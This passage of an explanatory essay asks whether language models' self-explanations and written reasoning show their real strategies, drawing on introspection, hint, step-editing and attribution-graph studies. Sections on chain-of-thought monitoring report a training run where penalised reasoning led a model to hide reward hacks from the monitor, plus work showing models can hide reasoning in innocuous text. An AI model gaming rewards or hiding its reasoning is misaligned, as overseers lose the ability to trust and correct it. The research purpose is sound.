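These results count against the strongest form of the reconstruction view, on which a model can only repeat common explanations, but they do not show that the models introspected. Plunkett and colleagues point out that learning to choose by certain weights may also have taught the models to state those weights. The task also differs from a strategy report. The models only had to report how much each feature counted, because the question already stated that they were weighing features. A model asked how it added 36 and 59 would have to identify the procedure itself.

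### Training models to explain what happens inside them

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* comes closer to asking about procedures. In one task, the researchers replaced part of a model's internal state as it completed a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of". They then trained models to predict whether the change would alter the completion, and to what. In another task, the models predicted how removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would affect the answer. The table shows how often each model got the whole prediction right when the model it had to explain was Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

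| Model giving the explanation | Changed internal state | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 64% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after training | 54% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B, without training | 5% | 9% |

Trained Qwen explained itself better than trained Llama explained Qwen, which suggests that sharing the same internal states gives some advantage. But the last row matters more for everyday self-explanations, because people normally question models that haven't had this training.

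A model's advantage in describing itself may also come from its similarity to the model being described rather than from privileged access. When the researchers trained models to describe what Llama-3.1-8B's features respond to, Llama-3-8B, a close relative, did as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) mentions a similar finding about judgements of language, where similarity between models explained most of the apparent advantage of self-reports.

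### Injected concepts

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tested Claude models that had not been specially trained to report on themselves. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded the internal activity associated with a word such as "bread" and added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He had told the model that he might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials, before it had written anything that could reveal the concept. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

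Another of Lindsey's experiments tests explanations given after the fact more directly. He put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it did not belong and then asked the model about it. The model normally called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's internal activity from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal activity as well as on the visible text. A faithful self-explanation would need some connection of this kind. The experiment also shows that a model can be misled into claiming it intended a word that someone else chose.

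*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces part of how Google's Gemma3-27B notices an injection. One group of features responds to the disturbance and suppresses another group that would otherwise lead the model to answer "no". The model can detect injections only after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before that, it claimed to notice an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. When the researchers removed the internal signal that leads the assistant version to refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 11% to 64%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7%. Some failures to report an injection therefore reflect trained reluctance rather than a lack of information.

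Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that noticing an injection shows self-monitoring, because a model might only detect that something is unusual. To test this, they added trials in which they left the model's internal activity alone but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often called these injected thoughts too. When the researchers added "manipulated prompt" as a third option, neither model could reliably tell manipulated prompts from injected thoughts. The researchers could not run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey had used, so his results may reflect a better ability in those models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) raises a related concern, that models can detect an injection without being able to identify the injected concept.

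Injections are also artificial, and a model might not have similar access to activity that arises naturally. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) gives some evidence that models do have this access. The components that detect injected disturbances also help models report signals they produce themselves, although the researchers had trained those models to make such reports.

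Even so, naming an injected concept is very different from describing a procedure. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people can report the contents of their thinking but doubted that they can observe the processes behind it. Most of the successes with untrained models concern contents, such as the presence of "bread", whereas "I carried the 1" is a claim about a process. Predicting the effect of a change to one's own internal state is closer to that kind of claim, and untrained Qwen was right 5% of the time on that task.

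## The view that written reasoning is part of the computation

A chain of thought can be part of the process that produces a model's answer, whereas a self-explanation describes that process afterwards. When the chain of thought is part of the process, a reader can see some of the computation directly, just as a teacher can follow long division on paper without asking the pupil to recall the steps.

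### Why some problems need written steps

The case for this view starts from the limited number of dependent steps a model can do in one forward pass, before it has to produce a token. The layers run in order, and a step that needs an earlier result has to happen in a later layer. Independent steps can run side by side, like the two pathways Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. Once a model writes a result down, that result enters again at the first layer, so the model can use all its layers for the next steps.

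Suppose a model has 40 layers, each layer can do one dependent step, and a problem takes 100 such steps. The first pass reaches step 40, the second reaches step 80, and the third finishes. The model must therefore write at least two intermediate results, unless it guesses or has memorised the answer. Two are enough, so the model could do nearly all the other steps without writing them down. The argument also doesn't show that the model must write those two results in a form that people would understand.

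In practice, models seem to write out their reasoning fairly openly when they need it to reach an answer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave models clues to questions they could not feasibly answer otherwise. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that when a model needed a chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to tell that the model was using it. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026), Emmons and colleagues similarly concluded in 2025 that reasoning tends to be faithful if the model needs it to perform well.

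There are two reasons not to conclude too much from this. The monitor had to tell whether a model used a clue, which is easier than telling what procedure it followed. Models also may not act on difficult clues. *LLM CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires…*, a post about a similar experiment, points out that a model might be unable to decode a complex clue or might be less inclined to follow it, and that the experiment cannot distinguish these cases. In either case, the result would not show that a model reveals a clue when it is able and inclined to use it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) disputes the link between a model needing its written reasoning and being open in it.

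The limit also depends on how developers build the model. OpenAI's Astra runs some of its layers repeatedly, a technique called recurrent depth, so part of its reasoning never appears as text. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also said that the longest chain of dependent steps in frontier models, including Astra, is at most twice as long as in GPT-4, according to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI新模型陷入失控争议，首席科学家回应* (Lü, 2026). In the example above, if the limit doubled to 80 steps, the model would have to write only one intermediate result instead of two. The argument still applies to long enough problems, but a newer model may not need to write out its working on a problem that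 forced an older one to.

### What hint experiments measure

The best-known evidence against trusting chains of thought comes from hint experiments. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. If the model switches from C to B, the hint probably caused the switch. The researcher then checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. Researchers usually report how often the model acknowledged the hint when the hint changed its answer.

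Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. They gave models similar questions that differed in a biasing feature, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert or a pattern in where the correct answers appeared in the examples. These features changed the models' answers, but their written reasoning did not mention them. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay sceptical of how people use this result, explains that the result rules out a simple picture in which the question affects the reasoning and only the reasoning affects the answer. A model can always use the question as well as its own text.

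Chen and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. When one of their six kinds of hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) introduced the work to a general audience.

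*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 498 questions with the same six kinds of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 of the 41,832 runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low rates in the 2025 study do not hold for all reasoning models. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

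These rates also depend on the hint and on how acknowledgements are classified. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. In Young's own data, three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Young also searched for keywords that suggest an acknowledgement and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. These figures are imprecise because a keyword is not always an acknowledgement, but someone who reads only the final answers clearly misses many acknowledgements.

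These rates don't measure whether a model used the method it described. Suppose a model is given a long multiplication and a note that a colleague got 4,982. The model might mention the note, say it will check it, and then write partial products adjusted to reach 4,982, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a user's answer to the cosine problem. It would pass the hint test even though the multiplication it wrote out did not produce the answer. Another model might multiply step by step but use the note to decide one digit it was unsure of. If it never mentioned the note, it would fail the test, although most of its answer came from the method it described.

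*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that hints often work in this second way, by biasing choices that a model makes during its reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also objects to treating every unmentioned hint as proof of unfaithfulness, since a model's internal computation may not reduce to a step-by-step account. Both points about procedures are reasonable, but they are less reassuring for someone who wants to know why a model chose an answer, because a hint such as an expert's opinion can matter a great deal even when it changes only one step. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers that build chains of thought into their models or datasets also treat them as a way to interpret the model, which is too much to assume.

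A model can also act on an obvious hint within a single forward pass, as a LessWrong commenter on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* points out. The commenter is more hopeful about reasoning that takes too many dependent steps to do without writing. Low acknowledgement rates for easy hints are therefore compatible with METR's results on clues that required a chain of thought. A researcher has to change the written steps to find out whether an answer depends on them.

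### Changing a step and letting the model continue

Jia and Mu (2026) did this at scale in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps, changed one step, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. They changed a number or an arithmetic operation in some steps, and inserted a false claim or reversed a conclusion in others. The model then either reached the right answer without mentioning the error, pointed out the error and recovered, or followed the error to a wrong answer.

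The table gives their results for Google's Gemma-2-9B on school maths problems (GSM8K), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) and hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The accuracy column shows how often the model was right before any change.

| Questions | Accuracy | No comment, right answer | Corrected the error | Followed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
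| Exam questions | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The harder the questions were for the model, the more often an error in the text led to a wrong answer, which fits the argument that models rely on their text when they need it. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because Jia and Mu changed numbers and operations only in the school maths problems and used false claims and similar changes in the other two sets. When they ran the missing combinations, false statements in school maths led to wrong answers only 6.5% of the time, while changed numbers in a difficult set of multistep arithmetic problems did so 64.5% of the time.

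Jia and Mu conclude that difficulty matters far more than the kind of change, but their arithmetic results suggest that the kind of change matters too. On the multistep arithmetic problems and two similar tasks, non-numerical changes led to wrong answers 18.6% to 24.2% of the time, compared with 64.5% for changed numbers. One would expect this if the model was calculating with the numbers it had written and relying less on the remarks around them.

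The low figure for school maths is harder to interpret. Jia and Mu take it to mean that Gemma ignores its own reasoning on easy problems. But Gemma could still see the question and the earlier, correct steps, and it could write more after the change. It may have redone the damaged step in its next line, in which case the answer still depended on written reasoning, though not on the number that Jia and Mu had changed. The same problem affects models that check their work. Fewer errors led to wrong answers in a small reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, but the model may have corrected those errors, which would require reading its own text.

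A wrong answer is not conclusive either, because a confident false statement might have misled the model. That would show that the model had read the statement, but not that it was carrying out the procedure in the text. For arithmetic, a more informative test is whether the total changes by exactly the amount that the altered number implies. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* uses this test with partial products.

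### Copying the last number

The position of the changed number also matters. Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, tested three small models on school maths problems they had already solved. He edited each chain of thought, put it back, and had the model give its final answer at once, with no room for further working. These are the results for two of the models:

| Reasoning supplied to the model | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
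|---|---|---|
| Wrong numbers in the steps, right answer left in | 100% correct | 99% correct |
| Right steps, but a wrong number in place of the answer | 8% | 8% |
| Right steps, cut off before the answer appears | 40% | 18% |
| No reasoning | 11% | 2% |

The models mostly copied the last number. Nonsense working above a right answer made almost no difference, and correct working above a wrong number hardly helped. Qwen copied a wrong number 89% of the time when it came after "the answer is", but 45% of the time when it stood alone.

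This result alone is weak evidence about whether the models calculated as they wrote, because Liu tested only how they got from a finished text to a final answer. A person who has added a column of figures on paper will also copy the total from the bottom line, even though the working above it produced that total. Liu's third row shows that the steps contained information the models could use, because both models did better with the steps than with no reasoning. In about three-quarters of the problems they recovered this way, the answer was one operation away from the last visible step.

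The result mainly shows how experiments on written reasoning can mislead. A model that copies the last number regardless of the steps may appear to ignore its reasoning if a researcher changes an early step but leaves the total at the end, and may appear to depend on its reasoning if the researcher changes the total instead. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were already better at rejecting a misplaced number, so much larger current models may not behave this way.

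### Answers that form before the reasoning

A model might also settle on an answer internally and then write reasoning that leads to it. Researchers call this "think-to-talk", as opposed to "talk-to-think", in which the answer takes shape as the model writes. Think-to-talk reasoning appears before the answer in the text, but the model writes it after settling on the answer, so it is no better than a self-explanation at showing how the model got there. Du and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues that found models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

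Du and colleagues measured how much each step in a chain of thought changes the chance of a particular answer. They stopped the chain just before a step, let the model continue 50 times, and recorded the share of continuations that reached its original answer. They then did the same from just after the step. The step's importance is the share after it minus the share before it. In one geometry problem, a step that raised the possibility that the model had misplaced a point increased the share from about 0.52 to 0.94, so its importance was 0.42. An earlier step, which raised the possibility of an error in setting up the problem, had no effect.

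They also used this method to see when a correct answer became likely. In 24% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses with thinking mode off, a correct answer was more likely than not from the first step to the last. With thinking mode on, the figure was 61%. Du and colleagues conclude that thinking mode helps mostly because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins".

This conclusion goes too far. Each of the 50 continuations includes fresh reasoning, so a high share at the start means that the model will probably get the answer right if it is allowed to write, not that it already has the answer. An adult with a pencil is very likely to multiply 345 by 27 correctly, but does not know the product before starting. To show that the answer came first, researchers would need to make the model answer immediately or find the answer in its internal activity.

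Du and colleagues' results for wrong answers are better evidence that the text matters. Models were bound for their particular wrong answer from the start in only 1–3% of wrong responses with thinking mode off, and in 12.4% with it on. In most other cases, the wrong answer became likely as the model wrote. Harder problems also had more steps that made a difference. The hardest competition problems almost always had at least one, while the school maths problems often had none. This agrees with Jia and Mu's results, although Du and colleagues did not alter the text.

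Even when some steps matter, readers may not be able to tell which ones. Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text. The more capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best possible score. Training a model for the task helped a lot on responses with wrong final answers but much less on those with correct ones. A chain of thought can therefore be part of the computation and still mislead readers about how the model solved the problem, for instance if a prominent check contributed nothing.

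### When training changes the report

Training can also change what a model writes about a strategy that it continues to use. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended.

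Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the figures for the run, which was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released. During training, language about hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that looked for language about hacking would therefore have made the problem appear to be going away.

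In a comparison run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the amount of discussion about hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty probably caused the reduced discussion, rather than a shift to new hacks that needed less of it. The result shows that training can remove a strategy from a model's reports without removing it from the model's behaviour. It doesn't perfectly demonstrate that reports can change while strategy stays fixed, because the hacking itself increased.

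The effect was also incomplete, since the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks at the end. This matters for the argument that difficult problems force a model to write its steps down. If a shortcut needs no written working, as many probably don't, the model can use it without mentioning it. If a strategy needs written steps, the same pressure might make the model stop using it or disguise the steps. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can hide reasoning in text that appears to be about something else. Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and it gives this run as an example of why.

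### When a chain of thought is good evidence of strategy

A chain of thought is evidence only about the answer that follows it. If a model writes out 36+59 column by column and then gives 95, it may have carried the 1 in that text. This would not show that it carries when it answers directly, because asking for written steps may have changed its strategy, an effect called reactivity. Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of carrying could therefore be wrong about its direct answer but still describe well what it would do if asked to show its working.

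The evidence for this view is strongest on problems that the model usually gets right with written steps and usually gets wrong without them. Adding 36 and 59 is a poor test because even a small model can do it without writing steps. A newer model may also no longer need written steps for problems that were hard for older ones. Comparing accuracy with and without written steps shows that writing helps, but a model might benefit from the extra tokens without using the stated steps. In some experiments that Liu cites, meaningless filler provided some of the benefit of written reasoning.

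The answer should therefore also respond to changes in the steps as the stated method predicts. In arithmetic, researchers should make these changes before the total appears, so that the model can't copy the old total. A model that notices the change and corrects it has not failed the test, but the result is weaker evidence about its method. If the developers have penalised certain kinds of reasoning, a strategy's absence from the text is poor evidence that the model isn't using it. A written step that passes these tests is still good evidence that the model used that step.

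Even then, the evidence shows only that the model used one written result to produce the next. Suppose a model writes "6+9=15, carry the 1", and changing the carried digit changes the tens digit of the answer accordingly. This is good reason to believe that the model used the carry, but it doesn't show how the model got 15 from 6 and 9.

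## The view that only internal evidence can settle the matter

Written steps cannot show how a model got the 15 in "6+9=15". This view therefore holds that researchers must find the strategy inside the model and confirm it by intervention. Different internal procedures can give the same answers, so on this view no record of the answers can show which procedure the model used.

A diagnostic problem can distinguish two strategies only if someone has thought of both. Before Lindsey and colleagues traced 36+59, a psychologist might have tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku carries or recalls its answers from a memorised table. If the results had ruled out the table, carrying would have seemed to be the right explanation, because nobody had considered the estimate-plus-units method. This is probably a bigger problem with models than with children because models learn their own strategies during training,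 as Anthropic points out, and a list of human methods may not include them.

Explanations raise a similar problem. *What Would Falsify It?* points out that when an explanation doesn't mention a hint that changed the answer, the computation that produced the explanation may or may not have used the hint.

### How an attribution graph works

Lindsey and colleagues identify procedures with attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model's features influence one another on the way to a single output token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to build one:

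1. **Train a stand-in.** Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore train a second network to imitate the part of each layer that processes each position separately, using features that are mostly inactive at any one time. The largest stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active per token.
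2. **Correct it for one prompt.** The stand-in makes errors, so the researchers add the missing activity back as unexplained "error nodes". They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones, and hold them fixed. The stand-in then gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt.
3. **Calculate the influences.** One feature's direct effect on another is its own activity multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. A feature with activity 2 and a connection of strength 0.5 contributes 1. Each feature adds up the contributions it receives and becomes active if the total passes a threshold.
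4. **Prune and label.** Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of connections. The researchers remove those that matter little to the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. They then label the remaining features by hand and group similar ones together.

The corrections in step 2 guarantee that the outputs match, so the match is not evidence that the stand-in and the model use the same procedure. A graph is a hypothesis, which the researchers test by changing features in the original model. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and when the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin,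 so if the model had said it first worked out the state, its report would have been correct but incomplete.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph for 36+59 in the same way. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91 instead of the expected 92. They warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

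The 98 doesn't rule out carrying either. Adding 9 and 9 produces a carry just as adding 6 and 9 does, so a model that carried would also have gone from 95 to 98. A better test would make the last-digit pathway represent 1+1 and leave the size estimate unchanged. Carrying would then give 82, while the estimate-plus-units method would give 92. Suppressing the last-digit features left the features for a sum near 92 mostly intact, which is stronger evidence against carrying because it suggests that the estimate did not depend on the ones digits.

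### A square root and a cosine

Attribution graphs can also check the steps in a chain of thought. Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku:

| Problem | What the model wrote | What the graph contained |
|---|---|---|
| √0.64 | It took the square root | Features that compute √64 = 8 |
| cos(23423) | It claimed to use a calculator | No sign of a real calculation |
| cos(23423), after the user said the final answer was 4 | It gave the cosine as 0.8, then multiplied by 5 | Features that compute 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 |

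In the last case, the model was about to multiply the cosine by 5, so it wrote 0.8, which would make the final answer 4. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or dividing by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8, which confirms that those features helped produce it.

The researchers also changed the answer that the user suggested. On the cosine problem, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the suggested answer. On the square root problem, the model always found that √64 is 8 and reached the correct answer, despite some second-guessing.

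Anyone can change a hint without seeing inside the model, and that test alone would have shown that the hint controlled the value the model presented as a cosine. The graph also shows how the model got from the hint to 0.8. No one needed the graph to catch the false claim about the calculator, since the model did not have one.

The calculator case also shows that graphs are better at confirming a step than at ruling one out. Lindsey and colleagues say that the model could have been doing a computation their method missed, such as favouring certain digits because cosines are often close to 1 or −1. The same caution applies to 36+59, because the case against carrying rests partly on not finding a carry. These examples were also easier than an investigation that starts with no suspicion, because the researchers had a clear idea of what they might find.

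### Clocks, heuristics and a shared module

If internal evidence can settle which strategy a model uses, researchers who examine its internals should reach compatible answers, but their accounts of how models add sound quite different.

Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, described language models as doing arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They examined individual neurons and found many that responded to simple patterns, such as a result within a certain range or with a certain remainder. Each neuron slightly boosts the answers that fit its pattern, and the correct answer gets the largest combined boost. On this account, no single neuron computes the sum and the model follows no single algorithm.

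Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They found that GPT-J, an older open model, and two others represent a number *a* approximately as

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

where the periods T₁ to T₄ are 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle, and counting upwards goes round the circle once every T numbers. The first entry, *a*, grows steadily and stretches the circles into a helix, like a coiled spring. The matrix C turns these nine numbers into the much longer list that the model works with.

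In their "Clock" algorithm, the model adds two numbers by adding their angles on each circle, using the identity

cos(2π(a+b)/T) = cos(2πa/T) · cos(2πb/T) − sin(2πa/T) · sin(2πb/T)

and a similar one for the sine. On the circle with period 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. Together they make 540°, which is the same position as 180°, where all numbers ending in 5 lie. On the circle with period 100, the angles add up to 342°, the position of 95.

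Ameisen and colleagues note that a model still adds fairly well when researchers keep only the parts of its activity that encode size and these circular positions. This result shows that the helix contains most of the information the model needs. It is weaker evidence that the model uses the trigonometric formula, because the model could use the same positions in another way.

*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an addition module in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, the model with circular numbers discussed earlier. Goodfire found that the same module handles numbers, weekdays and months. To find the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. If its explanation described counting through the months one by one, that explanation would be plausible but unfaithful.

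To test the module, the researchers moved its output around all the circles at once while the model answered a question about months, and the answer changed to the expected month. They had to make the output many times stronger than normal, so the experiment doesn't show exactly what happens in ordinary use. But a large disturbance alone would be unlikely to do that, so the result is still good evidence that the module can control the answer.

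These accounts conflict less than their names suggest. Nikankin and colleagues also studied GPT-J, so a difference in models does not fully explain the disagreement. They described neurons, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark described the representations that neurons read and write. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 is a heuristic on its own, but it can also be part of a computation on the circle with period 10.

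The circles also resemble the estimate-plus-units method. Neighbouring numbers lie close together on the circle with period 100, so a slightly imprecise position gives only a number's approximate size. They lie further apart on the circles with shorter periods, which can determine the last digit. Ameisen and colleagues see their features as high- and low-precision versions of the Clock method, and they also found heuristics like those of Nikankin and colleagues.

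Ameisen and colleagues also explain why the model needs a step that looks up digit pairs. Suppose a feature receives a separate contribution from each number in a sum. Its inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 then add up to the same total as its inputs for 1+3 and 2+4, because both pairs of sums contain the same numbers in the same places. If the feature passes its threshold for both 1+4 and 2+3, it must also pass it for at least one of the other two sums, neither of which makes 5. Such a feature therefore can't detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, so the model needs an intermediate step.

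Some disagreement remains. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for numbers that start with particular digits, such as 95, and circles don't describe these well, so the Clock account may be incomplete, or Claude may differ from GPT-J. This matters less for judging strategy reports than the fact that none of the accounts includes a carried 1. But a description of neurons doesn't by itself rule out carrying, just as a description of transistors doesn't show whether a calculator carries. Researchers also need to show that nothing in the circuit does the job of a carry.

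### What would show that an explanation used the cause

Even a perfect account of how a model adds numbers would not show whether the model's explanation of its method draws on that process. *What Would Falsify It?*, published in September 2026, proposes a standard of evidence for claims that an explanation does draw on the process it describes.

The experiments behind the proposal use a hint like those described earlier, a sentence saying that an expert chose a particular wrong option. Adding the hint raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models' explanations mentioned the expert only 0.4% to 6.4% of the time. The experiments test whether the computation behind an explanation still depends on which option the expert named.

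The proposal covers three kinds of internal evidence that researchers often treat as proof that a model uses some piece of information. Each can arise for another reason, so each needs its own control:

| Evidence | Other possible reason | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the effect | Those components matter for writing in general | Test similar components of equal general importance |
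| Activity copied from the answering stage changes the explanation | Any copied activity would change it | Copy activity from a prompt where the expert names a different option |
| A pattern in the model's activity reveals the expert's choice | The model contains the information but doesn't use it | Fit a pattern in the same way after scrambling the labels |

The evidence from these three models failed the controls. Copying activity from the answering stage changed the measure of the explanation by 0.194, compared with 0.189 when the activity came from a prompt where the expert named a different option. Almost all of the effect came from the copying itself, regardless of which option the activity represented.

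The most striking failure was in Llama-3.2-3B. A fitted pattern accounted for about 95% of the variation it was meant to capture, and removing it had a small but clear effect on the explanation. This effect was larger than that of removing a random pattern resembling the model's normal activity, a result many researchers would have found convincing. But removing a pattern fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, and the standard requires less than 50%, with allowance for statistical uncertainty.

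A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed one of the tests, but the change to its internal activity was about three times as large as in one control and twelve times as large as in the other. The size of the change may therefore explain the larger effect.

These failures do not show that the explanations ignored the expert. Under the standard, a failure means only "not established". The main test changed the model's activity at a single position, and the model could still read the sentence about the expert in the prompt, so a small effect is unsurprising. Changing the expert's choice also made the expert disagree with the answer the model was explaining, so the design cannot separate the effect of the choice from the effect of disagreement.

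The proposal is still useful because it identifies what many earlier studies lack. Hint experiments usually examine only the text, and research on introspection mostly tests whether reports are accurate. Some studies change internal activity but use random changes as their control, which would have been too lenient a test for Llama-3.2-3B. The standard also requires researchers to choose where to intervene before they see the results. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect, although they labeled and grouped their features in advance.

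Testing a model's explanation of how it added 36+59 would be harder than testing its explanation of an answer it gave after a hint. Researchers can easily insert an expert's opinion into a prompt or change it, but they cannot yet make a model carry the one as easily. They would need to change how the model adds while keeping the problem and the answer the same, then check whether its explanation changed to match. As a control, they would need to make a change of similar size that didn't affect the method.

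### What the graphs miss

Attribution graphs capture only part of a model's computation, and Anthropic said in 2025 that understanding one took a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of only tens of words. At that rate, studying a thousand sums one at a time would take thousands of hours. Arithmetic is unusually favourable because researchers can reuse feature labels based on all 10,000 sums.

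Attribution graphs have a large gap because they treat attention patterns as fixed and don't explain how the model formed them. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to pick the year World War II ended from three options, its graph traced the answer "B" to features that respond to text after "(B)". The graph did not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct, because that part of the computation determined where the model attended. A strategy that depends on choosing what to attend to could be almost invisible in such a graph.

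The stand-in can also change the apparent number of steps. Its features can affect many later layers directly, so it may replace a chain of small steps with one large one. In one example, a version without these long connections produced a path through seven Copenhagen features. The usual version collapsed them into the first layer and hid how Copenhagen and Denmark features repeatedly strengthened each other. Merging steps this way makes a graph easier to read, but it is a serious drawback if the aim is to learn which steps a model took.

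People can also misread the features. When Ameisen and colleagues looked only at examples of ordinary text, they thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, when it was actually for adding 6 and 9. They caught the mistake because they could check the feature against every two-digit sum. Most of what a model does has no such complete set of problems to check against.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn more broadly that several interpretability methods, including causal ones, can give plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained connections. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent responses because they hadn't corrected for the number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit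 alternatives and report how uncertain it is. The addition results are less vulnerable to this criticism than a plausible diagram would be, because changing a feature changed the model's answer in a largely predictable way.

Other methods may avoid some of these problems. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues for the working hypothesis that researchers can understand most neurons directly, without a stand-in. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its layers. A tool like this might quickly reveal whether a model represents a 15 or a carried 1 while it adds. But finding a carried 1 would not show that the model used it, so researchers would still need to intervene.

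The Anthropic team that developed attribution graphs used to focus on fully understanding how models work, but now favours research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, December 2026). Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). These decisions make it unwise to assume that a full account of how models work will arrive soon, though they do not show that one is impossible.

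Lindsey's reasons also support looking inside models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. As models do more reasoning without writing it down, internal evidence becomes more valuable, even if it remains incomplete.

### Why behaviour still matters

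Behavioural tests work on models whose internals are closed to outside researchers, including most of the strongest ones. Neuronpedia, a site for exploring the insides of models, reports that several groups have reproduced the attribution graph method, with tools for open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. These models are small and may use different strategies from larger ones. Someone who can only send text to a model has to rely on its answers, its descriptions of its strategy, and how both change with the problem.

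Behaviour also provides an independent check on accounts based on internal evidence. If a stand-in for the model misrepresents it, graphs built from the stand-in may all contain the same mistake, but the model's answers to new problems do not depend on the stand-in. A proposed procedure should predict those answers, including the wrong ones. Researchers can test its predictions on thousands of problems in the time it takes to study one graph.

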